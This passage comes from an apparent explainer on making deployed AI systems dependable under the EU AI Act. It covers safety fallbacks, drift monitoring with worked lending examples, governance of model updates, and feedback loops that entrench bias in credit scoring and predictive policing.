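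For example, an AI model might steer a warehouse robot at 2 metres per second. The simple controller can only brake, at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every 0.2 seconds, the robot can travel another 0.4 metres before the next check. The monitor should therefore switch to the simple controller when an obstacle is within 2.4 metres. Engineers can show that the robot will stop in time without understanding the AI model, as long as they verify the brakes, the distance sensor and the monitor, and ensure that the model cannot exceed 2 metres per second.

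The fallback reduces performance, because the robot will sometimes stop when the AI model could have steered around the obstacle. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) note in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that replacing AI with a traditional system at safety thresholds transfers well between applications but limits what the AI can do. The method also depends on the monitor having accurate information about the situation. If another AI model estimates the distance and fails to detect a glass door, the brakes will come on too late.

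Functional safety is the engineering discipline that deals with such protective functions. ISO and IEC's technical report TR 5469 (2024) applies it to AI. The report classifies AI by how much it influences a safety function and how fully existing safety standards can cover the technology. Where those standards can't fully cover it, the report discusses measures such as non-AI backups, monitors that keep outputs within safe limits, and diverse redundant components. The report contains only guidance, and ISO and IEC have been developing a three-part specification, TS 22440, to provide requirements.

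Neither document solves the bank's problem, because functional safety mainly concerns physical harm and no simple controller can be verified to make correct lending decisions. The bank can still use part of the idea by enforcing limits outside the model. For example, ordinary software could block automatic approval of any loan with repayments above a third of the applicant's income, whatever the model recommends. This would limit the damage from a wrong approval, though it would not make the model more accurate.

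### When the planned safe state is dangerous

Some systems have an obvious safe state that they can enter when redundant programs disagree, without having to determine which program is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. They also describe the Airbus A310, in which the system that moves the wing flaps disconnected itself if its two programs disagreed for too long. Disconnecting was acceptable because the crew had other procedures for landing safely.

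The right fallback response is harder to choose when it depends on what has just happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked but hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and didn't recognise that she was underneath. The car then followed its programmed response of pulling over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

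Staying still would have been safer in this case, although pulling over is usually sensible because a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause another collision. The car would have passed a test that only checked whether it pulled over after a collision. The perception system contributed to both the collision response and the choice of fallback, so its mistake undermined the plan meant to limit the harm.

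Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after certain collisions. Remaining stationary can also be unsafe, such as when a car has stopped on a railway crossing. In the EU, road vehicles come under separate type-approval rules, and Article 15 does not apply to them directly. But the providers it does cover also face the difficulty that the right fallback depends on the circumstances. A hospital sepsis alarm that shuts down whenever its data look unusual may be safe on a ward where nurses check patients every hour, but dangerous on one where they have come to rely on the alarm.

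## How can falling performance be detected after deployment?

A deployed system can get slightly worse at thousands of ordinary cases because the world has changed and no longer resembles its training data. Engineers call such changes drift. Fallback plans, which deal with outages and individual cases that look unusual, do little about the resulting decline. Buscemi and colleagues list drift detection among the checks they derive from Article 15.

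### Three kinds of drift

Inputs drift when different people start applying, which researchers call covariate shift. If the bank begins advertising on a student website, the share of applicants under 25 might rise from 8% to 20%. The model may still assess each applicant as well as before.

Outcome rates drift when more people default while defaulters and repayers each look much as they used to. Suppose a recession raises the share of applicants who would default from 5% to 8%. The model still ranks applicants correctly, but its estimates are too low. Everyone's odds of default (the risk divided by 1 minus the risk) have risen by a factor of (0.08 / 0.92) / (0.05 / 0.95), or about 1.65. An applicant with an estimated risk of 6% has a true risk of about 9.5%, so the bank approves her even though her true risk is above its 9.1% threshold.

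The relation between a model's inputs and the outcomes it predicts can change, which is often called concept drift. If fuel prices double, for example, self-employed drivers who used to be safe borrowers may begin to default, while office workers with the same incomes and debts go on repaying. The model then ranks some applicants in the wrong order, and raising all its estimates by the same factor would not correct the order.

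One event can cause more than one kind of drift. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a new lender that checks everyone's credit record for marketing. This adds an enquiry to each person's file, so a model that treats recent enquiries as a warning sign will overestimate their risk, although their finances have not changed.

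### What the bank can monitor straight away

Some signals are available as soon as an application arrives. The bank can count missing fields, late credit-bureau reports and implausible values. It can also track the average score, the share of applicants it refuses, and how often staff overrule the system.

Repayment results take much longer to observe. According to du Pisanie and colleagues, default usually means missing three payments in a 12-month cycle, so the full results for this month's loans will not be known for about a year. A missed first payment is an earlier sign, but it does not identify borrowers who start missing payments later.

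There is some evidence that data faults give early warning of falling performance. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months without model updates. Outcomes took between one day and eight weeks to arrive, depending on the system. Missing inputs and late data generally increased before or alongside the decline in the quality of the risk estimates. The decline had little connection with changes in patient demographics or, in the two systems that recorded them, with staff responses to alerts.

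All four systems belonged to the same organisation, and these associations don't prove that missing data caused the decline. But missing fields are easy to count, and the bank would want to fix a broken data feed even if accuracy had not yet fallen.

### The population stability index

Lenders commonly measure drift with the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides applicants into bands by score and compares the share in each band now (a, for actual) with the share when it developed the model (e, for expected):

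PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose the shares change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Score band | Expected share (e) | Actual share (a) | (a − e) × ln(a / e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The bank would therefore not raise an alarm, even though its share of high-risk applicants has risen by half.

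These levels are conventions that do not depend on the number of applicants or bands. With three bands and 10,000 applicants, chance alone would push the index above about 0.0006 in only one month in 20, so 0.063 almost certainly reflects a real change. With 100 applicants, that threshold would be about 0.06, so 0.063 could easily be due to chance.

The index also has the same value if the shares move in the opposite direction, from 40/30/30 to 50/30/20, so the bank has to look at the bands to see whether applicants have become riskier. The bank should also calculate the index for individual inputs. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that two inputs can change in ways that cancel out, leaving the average estimated risk unchanged.

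### Statistical tests and false alarms

The bank can use a two-sample test to calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one it found. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for instance, uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, such as the shares of applicants below each income level now and when the model was developed.

In large samples, such tests react to trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%, with 100,000 customers at each date. The p-value is 0.15%, so the bank would conclude that its customers had changed, but few people would rebuild a model because of it. They suggest measuring the size of the change instead, for example by how much the two distributions overlap. For the score bands above, the overlap is 40% + 30% + 20%, or 90%.

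Repeated testing adds false alarms. If the bank tests 20 inputs every month at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it will get about 12 false alarms a year. Staff may then start to ignore the alarms, as doctors do with drug alerts.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart handles repeated checks better because it adds up small deviations that point the same way. Let z be the number of standard errors by which this month's figure exceeds its normal level. The bank updates a running total S each month:

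new S = max(0, old S + z − 0.5)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds 5. Subtracting 0.5 makes the total drift back towards zero in normal times.

Suppose 4% of applications normally lack an employment history. With 10,000 applications a month, the standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. If the share rises to 4.3%, each month's figure will be about 1.5 standard errors above normal on average, and S will grow by about 1 a month. The alarm will come after about six months. A simpler rule that flags only months more than three standard errors above normal would take about 15 months on average.

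The chart would give a false alarm about once in 75 years for one input, or once in four years for 20 inputs. This assumes that normal months vary independently. If people borrow more every December, the bank should compare December with earlier Decembers.

Even a real change in inputs does not always make a model less accurate. In the loan data it examined, *CredWise* (2026) found that the PSI for the share of their credit limit that borrowers had used reached 0.33 in 2018, well above the usual alarm level, but it cautions that this does not prove the model had deteriorated. Accuracy can also fall when the inputs have not changed. If higher fuel prices cause previously safe borrowers to default, their application forms may look the same as before.

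### Waiting for repayments

The most direct check is to compare predictions with outcomes. In a normal month, the bank's system approves 8,650 applicants, of whom 100 (1.16%) default. Suppose the number of defaults for one month rises to 130, or 1.5%. The standard error is √(0.0116 × 0.9884 / 8,650), or about 0.115 percentage points, so the rise is about three standard errors. Chance alone would produce a rise this large about once in 700 months.

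This evidence is strong, but it arrives a year late. If the rate stays at 1.5%, the bank will make about 360 extra bad loans in the meantime, costing it roughly €1.8 million.

The calculation also treats 1.16% as the exact normal rate. If the bank had estimated it from a single earlier month, the difference would be only about two standard errors, so it should use an average over many months. The figures cover only people the system approved, which can also distort them.

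### Estimating accuracy before the outcomes arrive

Several methods are meant to shorten the wait for outcomes. The simplest is to add up the model's risk estimates for the people it approved. If the total is normally 100 expected defaults and this month it is 130, the bank can expect about 30 more defaults than usual. But this only works while the estimates are calibrated. In the recession example, the total would stay about the same while actual defaults rose.

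A related method, importance weighting, gives more weight to old cases that resemble current applicants, then recalculates accuracy from their known outcomes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that such methods commonly assume that inputs may change but their relation to outcomes does not. They can therefore help the bank when many more students apply, but not when the risk of lending to self-employed drivers changes.

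Another approach uses disagreement between models. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) train a model that can generate many slightly different versions of its final layer, all plausible given the training data. They measure how much these versions disagree with the main model on many samples of familiar cases to establish a normal range. The method raises an alarm if disagreement on new cases rises above that range.

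The method is meant to ignore harmless changes, such as new applicants whom every version assesses in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues prove that it can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, but only under certain assumptions about the change. A method that uses only inputs cannot detect a change that doesn't affect them.

A few real outcomes can therefore be very valuable. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method for monitoring performance under gradual changes. When its performance estimate is uncertain, the method selects cases for labelling. A hospital could ask a doctor to review the selected patients' records, but the bank can't label its cases this way because nobody can look up whether a new borrower will repay.

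Lenders face the further problem that they have outcomes only for applicants they approved. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) corrects for both this problem and changes in the inputs. Its method tracked true performance on intensive-care records better than methods that handled only one of the two problems. The method assumes that the recorded inputs explain which cases have outcomes. The correction could therefore be wrong if loan officers approved some people because of unrecorded impressions from interviews.

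### How often do deployed models get worse?

Studies of individual systems give mixed results. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate patients' risk of death or hospital admission within 90 days, using 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. The researchers found no significant deterioration in the model's performance from 2016 to 2018. By 2020, however, precision among the 10% of patients with the highest scores had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, and they estimated 18,288 additional false positives.

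Most of that fall seems to have come from a drop in the share of patients who died or went into hospital, from 3.8% to 3.0%, perhaps partly because people avoided hospitals during the pandemic. Since the model always flags a tenth of patients, a rarer outcome means more false alarms. Even if it had kept catching the same 48% of cases, its precision would have fallen to about 14.4%.

Nineteen of the model's inputs had also changed markedly, including the number of office visits and the use of telehealth. But when Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs they suspected of causing the decline, its performance deteriorated just as much. A monitor that tracked only inputs would have correctly signalled a problem, but the changes it detected were probably not the cause.

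All four systems in Kopanitsa's study got worse. For the one that predicts which patients will need intensive care, the AUC fell from 0.82 before deployment to 0.78 after the first six months, and the calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.71. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means that high estimates tend to be too high and low ones too low. In both acute-care systems, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, when the AUC had fallen by only 0.01, so a provider that tracked only the AUC would have noticed the decline later.

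A decline can show up in one metric and not in another, as it did with a different hospital model. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and simulated its use over the next six years. The model's AUC was 0.860 on the training data and averaged 0.875 afterwards. But its average error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need each day rose from 0.04 to 7.4. The 0.04 is an optimistic baseline because it was measured on the training data, but an error of seven beds could matter to a hospital. Retraining every six months raised the AUC to 0.893, and retraining every three months did not improve it further.

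Two studies of loans from LendingClub, an American online lender, appear to disagree. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) trained a model on loans made before 2010 and compared four ways of maintaining it from 2010 to 2018. Calibration error here is the average gap between estimated and actual default rates.

| Maintenance policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error |
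|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 3.5 points |
| Recalibration every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points |
| Retraining every year | 0.661 | 2.5 points |
| Updates only when drift is high | 0.641 | 3.2 points |

The last policy retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice, gaining over half of the improvement in AUC with far less work. However, Rahman and Tabassum chose the trigger levels using results from the same nine years, which a real lender could not have done in advance. They also assumed one year's outcomes would be available for the next year's update.

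*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour et al., 2026) found much less need for retraining. Models trained on loans from 2013 ranked loans from 2016 as well as they ranked loans from 2013, and models trained on 2016 loans had an AUC only 0.008 to 0.016 higher. But the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, which left a calibration error of 7 to 8 points. Adding a constant to the log-odds of every estimate removed 64% to 93% of that error.

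The two results may be compatible. LendingClub was a young company before 2010 and probably had far fewer loans to learn from, so part of the gain from retraining may have come from having more data rather than newer data. Some of the rise in defaults could also be an artefact, because the data set leaves out unresolved loans, and in later years these may include many that borrowers were still repaying on time. Shoeibi and colleagues could not check this. When they tested their method by artificially changing the relation between inputs and outcomes, it responded clearly only to the largest change, so they could have missed a smaller one.

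A model's accuracy can drop suddenly instead of declining steadily. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) followed forecasts of computer capacity for 16 time series and found sudden drops in accuracy in some, but no gradual decline common to all of them. A yearly check could miss such a drop for months.

### What to do after an alarm

As with robustness tests, the provider should set its thresholds in advance. The bank could investigate when missed defaults are two standard errors above normal, and restrict automatic approvals at three. Shoeibi and colleagues suggest responses to different patterns, though they have not tested whether these work. For the bank, the responses might look like this:

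| What the bank finds | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing bureau data jumps from 1% to 12% overnight | Data fault | Repair the feed and use the fallback plan meanwhile |
| Applicants are younger, but defaults match predictions | Changed inputs | Keep the model and check its accuracy for young people |
| Defaults are about 1.5 times the predicted rate in every risk band | Changed outcome rate | Recalibrate the estimates |
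| Only drivers default more than predicted | Changed relation | Review drivers' applications by hand and retrain |

Data faults are the quickest cause to check, so the investigation should start there. Retraining on faulty data would build the fault into the next model.

If the problem began with an update, the bank can roll back to the previous version. It needs to have kept the old model together with its thresholds and the code that prepares its inputs, since an old model can fail on data in a new format. Rollback does not help when conditions have changed, because the older model will usually fit them no better.

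A retrained model can also be worse than the one it replaces. In a shadow release, the new model scores real applications while the old one continues to make the decisions. The bank can check whether the new model runs fast enough, handles missing data and disagrees with the old one in unexpected places. It cannot learn whether applicants rejected by the old model but approved by the new one would have repaid their loans.

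In a staged release, the new model decides only a small share of applications at first. With 5% of applications, it would approve about 430 people a month, of whom about five would normally default. The bank would have to wait a year to count the defaults from the first month's loans, and even if there were ten instead of five, it could not rule out bad luck. Small stages are good for catching technical failures, but the bank should not treat a first month without problems as evidence that the new model is accurate.

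### Logs and monitoring plans

To investigate an alarm, the bank has to know what the system did at the time. For each application, it should record the inputs as they arrived, the model version, the score, the threshold, the decision and any change by staff. Without the version number, it could not tell whether a rise in defaults began with an update.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The draft standard prEN 18229-1, the first part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, would require these logs to help people identify risks and possible substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring, and allow deployers to follow the system's operation. An event can include something expected that does not happen, such as a nightly bureau update that never arrives. CEN opened the draft for comment on 28 May 2026, with publication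 planned for May 2027.

The provider decides how much to log based on the system's purpose and the harm it could cause. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires logs to be kept until the harm can be identified and traced to its cause. Article 19 of the Act sets a general minimum of six months, which would be too short for the bank because it needs a year to find out who defaulted.

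Post-market monitoring is the provider's systematic collection and analysis of data on how its system performs in use. The amended text of *Article 72* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires providers to do this throughout the system's lifetime, in proportion to its risks, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, as in Schnurr's example of the hospital alarms. A company that sells a credit-scoring system doesn't see whether borrowers repay their loans, so it should arrange for banks to share that data.

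The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The Commission was due to adopt a binding template by February 2026. It now has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template, three months before the requirements for Annex III systems take effect. Financial institutions that already have monitoring systems under financial services law can add the necessary elements to those systems if the protection is equivalent.

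According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, the monitoring duty has applied to products under Section A of Annex I since 2 August 2026. But the technical requirements that providers of these products are supposed to monitor, including Article 15, apply only from August 2028.

### Which updates need a new assessment?

A provider that responds to drift by changing its system has to repeat the conformity assessment if the change is a substantial modification. An unplanned change is a substantial modification if it affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. An unplanned extension of the bank's system from small loans to mortgages would normally count as one. A recession would not, because it does not change the system, though the bank would still have to deal with any loss of accuracy.

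Emergency retraining is harder to classify. Suppose the bank responds to the recession by retraining its model on six months of data instead of the usual 24. If the bank had not planned for this change, and the new model is less accurate for young applicants, the change could count as a substantial modification. The bank would then face a new assessment when it needs to fix the model quickly.

The provider can reduce this risk by planning such changes in advance and relying on the exemption in Article 43(4). The article contains little about how detailed the plan must be, but American rules for medical devices can serve as a model.

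The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) for devices that use AI. A plan includes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Manufacturers can then make the changes the plan covers without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Other changes may still require an application.

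The main difference is that the FDA examines the plan as part of its review of the device, whereas the bank would approve its own plan under internal control. A vague plan, such as "retrain when necessary", might satisfy the bank's reviewers but would be hard to defend later to a market surveillance authority.

A plan modelled on the American one could allow the bank to retrain every quarter with the same inputs and type of model, or sooner if missed defaults cross a set limit. It would specify the tests each version must pass overall and for each group, a shadow-release period, and the conditions for rollback. It would not cover new inputs or loan types. The plan should also require the bank to compare each version's accuracy with that declared in the instructions for use, not just with the previous version's. If the rules allowed the share of defaulters caught to fall by one percentage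 point with each quarterly update, it could drop from 80% to 68% in three years without any update breaking them.

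## How do feedback loops entrench bias?

A bank that detects drift will often retrain its model on recent loans. This works well if the change came from outside the bank, as in a recession. But if the bank's own decisions shaped the recent data, retraining can carry old mistakes into the new model.

### Five places where a loop can start

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts feedback loops into five kinds, according to what the system's decision changes. Lending can involve all five at once.

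| Loop | What the decision changes | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes to the system | Young people hear that the bank refuses people like them and stop applying |
| Individual | People's real circumstances | A refused applicant can't buy the van she needs for work, so her income falls |
| Feature | What the records show about people | A borrower repays on time and her credit score rises |
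| Outcome | The result the system is trying to predict | The bank charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes her more likely to default |
| Model | Which cases the next model learns from | The bank sees repayments only from people it approved |

The first three loops can affect a model that never changes, although Article 15's clause on feedback loops covers only systems that continue to learn. The last two occur only if the bank uses new outcomes to train or test a model.

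Sampling and model loops make the data less representative, while feature and outcome loops make the recorded values a worse measure of what the bank wants to know. Individual loops can be the hardest to notice because the data may be accurate. The woman without a van really has become a greater risk, but nothing in her file shows that an earlier refusal contributed to it.

People may also respond to a system deliberately. Pagan and colleagues give the example of applicants who open several credit lines to improve their records, which does not make them better at repaying. But a student who studies harder to meet a college's published entry requirements does become better qualified.

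### Loops can preserve, amplify or reduce bias

A feedback loop preserves a bias if the bias stays about the same size from one round to the next, and amplifies it if the bias grows. Some loops reduce bias. Pagan and colleagues showed this by simulating a website that recommends a video to 1,000 users from two groups.

In one version, the system initially underestimated the second group's interest in the video by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As users clicked or didn't click, the system received accurate new information about them, and the error disappeared.

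In another version, the second group really was less interested on average. Users who got no recommendation left the site, and the newcomers who replaced them tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The second group shrank from 504 users to 89 and stayed at about that level. The groups were almost equal in size at the start, so this loop created an imbalance rather than amplifying an existing one.

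These results depend on the researchers' assumptions, such as how newcomers pick a site, but they suggest that it is useful to ask of any loop whether the new data can reveal the system's mistakes. The clicks could reveal them in the first version but not in the second, because the people who could have shown that some of their group liked the video had left.

### The urn model of predictive policing

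Much of the research on feedback loops concerns predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen to help police decide where to patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn of coloured balls to explain the problem.

One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching area and puts the ball back. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour. She never finds crimes in the area she didn't visit, so she adds no balls for it that day.

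Suppose the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, although crime is equally common in both areas. The next ball she adds will be red with a probability of 60%, giving 61 red balls out of 101, and black with a probability of 40%, leaving 60 out of 101. The expected share of red balls is therefore

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 0.6

So the share stays at 60% on average, however long the process runs. The officer finds more crime in A only because she goes there more often, but her records continue to appear to confirm the original split.

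A single run can end above or below 60%. Ensign and colleagues show that the final share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting numbers. About 95% of runs that start with 60 red and 40 black balls settle between 50% and 69% red. The range widens to about 30% to 86% for runs that start with 6 red and 4 black, because the first few crimes have more influence when there are fewer records.

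Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 11% of her visits to A and 10% of her visits to B. If x is A's current share of the balls, the probability that the next new ball is red is

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

At x = 50%, the formula gives 52.4%, which is also A's true share of the crime. A sensible system would stop there, but at x = 52.4% the formula gives 54.8%, and it always gives more than x until x reaches 100%. In the long run, the officer patrols only A, even though A has just 52.4% of the crime.

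The proof shows where the process ends but not how long it takes. A rough calculation that ignores chance suggests that an urn starting with 50 balls of each colour would need about 7,000 recorded crimes for A's share to reach 60%, and more than a trillion for it to reach 90%. Discarding old records makes the drift much faster. If old balls disappear as new ones arrive, keeping the total at about 100, A's share reaches 90% after roughly 2,400 recorded crimes. A model trained only on recent data may therefore adapt better to outside changes but be more vulnerable to its own feedback loop.

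Ensign and colleagues simulated predictive policing with an urn model that discards older data, using estimated drug crime in two areas of Oakland, California. One area had 56.7% of the estimated crime, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving almost every patrol.

Crimes that residents report weaken the effect because they enter the records no matter where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives A a final share of 53.6% in the 11% and 10% example, close to the correct 52.4%. With the Oakland figures, it gives about 60%, compared with the correct 56.7%. The errors stay this small only if residents in both areas report crime in proportion to how much occurs, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful.

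### Simulations of Oakland and an invented city

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac applied a published policing algorithm from PredPol, then one of the largest American vendors, to Oakland's police records of drug crime. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with an artificial population that matched the city's demographics.

Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income districts as in the areas outside them. The algorithm would have sent police mainly to areas already over-represented in those records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, despite similar drug use.

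This part of the study shows an algorithm preserving a bias in its data. To test whether a feedback loop could amplify the bias, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which police recorded 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most of the crime was in the targeted places. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows what would happen if extra patrols found more crime, but it doesn't measure how much more they find in practice.

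Critics of the study objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that people do not always use drugs at home. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replied that the study used drug crime because health surveys provide an independent comparison, and that most drug use happens indoors. The objection about where people use drugs affects the comparison between groups more than the feedback loop. As Lum pointed out, even representative crime data become unrepresentative if police find extra crime in the places the algorithm selects.

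The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found the same in *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), which simulated two districts with equal crime. One initially received 20% of the patrols and the other 80%. When police patrolled in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed at 20/80. When they used naive Bayes, a basic machine-learning method, the second district was receiving every patrol after about 40 weeks.

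Even without a biased start, when each district began with half the patrols, naive Bayes ended up sending them all to one district. Across ten runs, each district ended up with all the patrols five times. The loop took 75 weeks to form in some runs and more than 400 in one. FRA concludes that such models can react to random differences in the data and enlarge them.

A second simulation had 25 neighbourhoods and concentrated patrols on the five with the highest forecasts. After a year, the system was overestimating crime in those five, even when the starting data were correct.

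FRA's results also suggest caution about relying on reported crime. Using reports weakened the feedback loop when residents of both districts were equally likely to report crime. But when residents of one district reported crime more than twice as often and true crime rates were similar, the district with less crime could receive most of the patrols.

The simulations were fully automatic, but FRA notes that real police would question the forecasts and consider other information. Another assumption in the simulations was that a police visit makes detecting a crime five times as likely. A smaller effect would presumably produce a weaker loop.

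### The Los Angeles field experiment

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined what happened when real officers used forecasts. According to the American news outlet The Markup (2021), the study was by PredPol's founders, who therefore had an interest in the result. However, the study's design was stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison.

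Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map with 20 target areas, each 500 feet square. Each map came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which.

The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between analyst days and algorithm days (p = 0.70). In the Southwest division, for example, 66.4% of those arrested on analyst days were Black, compared with 67.3% on algorithm days. These figures give a 95% confidence interval for the change of between a 1.6 percentage point fall and a 3.3 point rise, so the experiment could have detected a large shift across the whole division.

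The study had much less power to detect a shift inside the target areas, where the algorithm directly affected patrols. Arrests there roughly doubled on algorithm days, from 102 to 208 in Southwest. The share of Black people among those arrested rose from 70% to 76%, but with so few arrests, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of 17. The study's test of target areas in all three divisions found no significant difference (p = 0.40), but it could have missed a substantial one.

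Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to the algorithm choosing places with more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. But if police had more contact with residents on algorithm days, those residents would experience it whether or not the forecasts were accurate.

The comparison was also with human analysts, so the experiment would find no difference if officers already arrested Black people too often and did so equally on both kinds of day. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that they had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to an arrest.

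The experiment was even less suited to detecting a feedback loop. The algorithm used records of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. Victims report most of these crimes, so patrols had less influence on the data than they would on drug arrests. Because the two kinds of day alternated at random, crimes recorded on one kind of day could also influence the forecasts for the other. A bias that built up slowly in the shared records might affect both kinds of day and cancel out when they were compared. To detect it, researchers would need to keep separate areas on separate systems for months or years.

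The field experiment and the simulations are compatible because they concern forecasts based on different data. The experiment is evidence that forecasts from victims' reports did not greatly change who was arrested, at least in the short term. The simulations concern systems that learn from what patrols discover. The researchers who ran the experiment say that pessimism may be warranted if forecasts rely on arrests or on crimes that police have discretion to pursue.

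### Why wrongly refused applicants stay refused

The bank's data resemble the officer's, because it learns about repayment only from people it approves. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose 300 of the bank's 10,000 monthly applicants are seasonal workers, and 6% of them would default if given loans. The model puts their risk at 12%, perhaps because it was trained on data from a year when the harvest failed. The bank rejects anyone above 9.1%, so it refuses them all. It then has no repayment records for them, so the next model's training data contains no evidence that the estimate was too high.

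The mistake costs the bank money too. With the earlier figures of €500 profit on a good loan and a €5,000 loss on a default, each approval would have earned 0.94 × €500 − 0.06 × €5,000, or €170 on average. The bank forgoes €51,000 in profit a month, but this does not appear in its accounts.

Suppose the model made the opposite mistake and estimated a 6% risk of default when the true risk was 12%. The bank would approve all 300 applicants and expect 18 to default, but 36 would. Within about a year, the bank would have strong evidence that the model was wrong. Selective labels therefore let the bank correct underestimates of a group's risk, while overestimates persist.

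Ordinary testing does not solve this, because the test data have the same gap. If the bank measures accuracy on approved loans, the seasonal workers it wrongly refused are also missing from the test set, so the model's score could improve every quarter without the model becoming any fairer to them.

A few exceptions may get through, such as seasonal workers with large savings. Their repayments help, but the model may learn only that people with large savings are safe. In one version of the website simulation by Pagan and colleagues, the system learned only about users to whom it had recommended the video. Its predictions soon became accurate for the group that received most of the recommendations. They took far longer to improve for the other group, and improved only because random variation occasionally led the system to recommend the video to someone in that group.

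Discarding old data can make the bias worse. If the bank trains only on loans from the last 24 months, it will eventually have no seasonal workers in its data. The model will then score them based on the borrowers they most resemble, and the bank will have no way to check whether the comparison is fair.

### Medical warnings that change the outcome

Hospitals usually observe what happens to patients whether or not the system raises an alert. The difficulty is instead that the alert can change what happens or what doctors record.

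Suppose a model raises alerts for 500 patients with similar symptoms, 200 of whom (40%) would deteriorate without treatment. Treatment prevents half of these cases, so the records show only 100 patients deteriorating. The model's precision then appears to be 20%, even though 40% of its alerts were correct, and more effective treatment would make it appear lower still.

If the hospital retrains the model on these records without accounting for treatment, the new model will estimate a 20% risk for such patients, which is below the 30% alert threshold, so it won't raise alerts for them. Doctors will then treat fewer of them, and more will suffer the deterioration that the first model helped prevent. The model after that may start raising alerts for them again.

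Alerts can also make a model look better than it is, as may have happened in the test of Epic's second sepsis model. Suppose 100 of 500 flagged patients really have sepsis, and the alerts lead doctors to order tests and drugs that result in another 80 being recorded as septic. Precision then appears to be 36% instead of 20%.

Missed cases can disappear from the records in the same way. Suppose the model also misses 50 patients with sepsis, and doctors recognise only 20 of them. The true sensitivity is 100 out of 150, or 67%, but the records show 180 flagged cases and 20 missed ones, which gives a sensitivity of 90%. If the hospital trains its next model on those records, that model will learn to repeat the false alarms and overlook the same kinds of patient.

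This effect could be strong, because inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment described earlier usually gave a wrong rating when the suggestion was wrong. If a hospital used such ratings as training labels, the next model would be trained to treat many of the machine's errors as correct.

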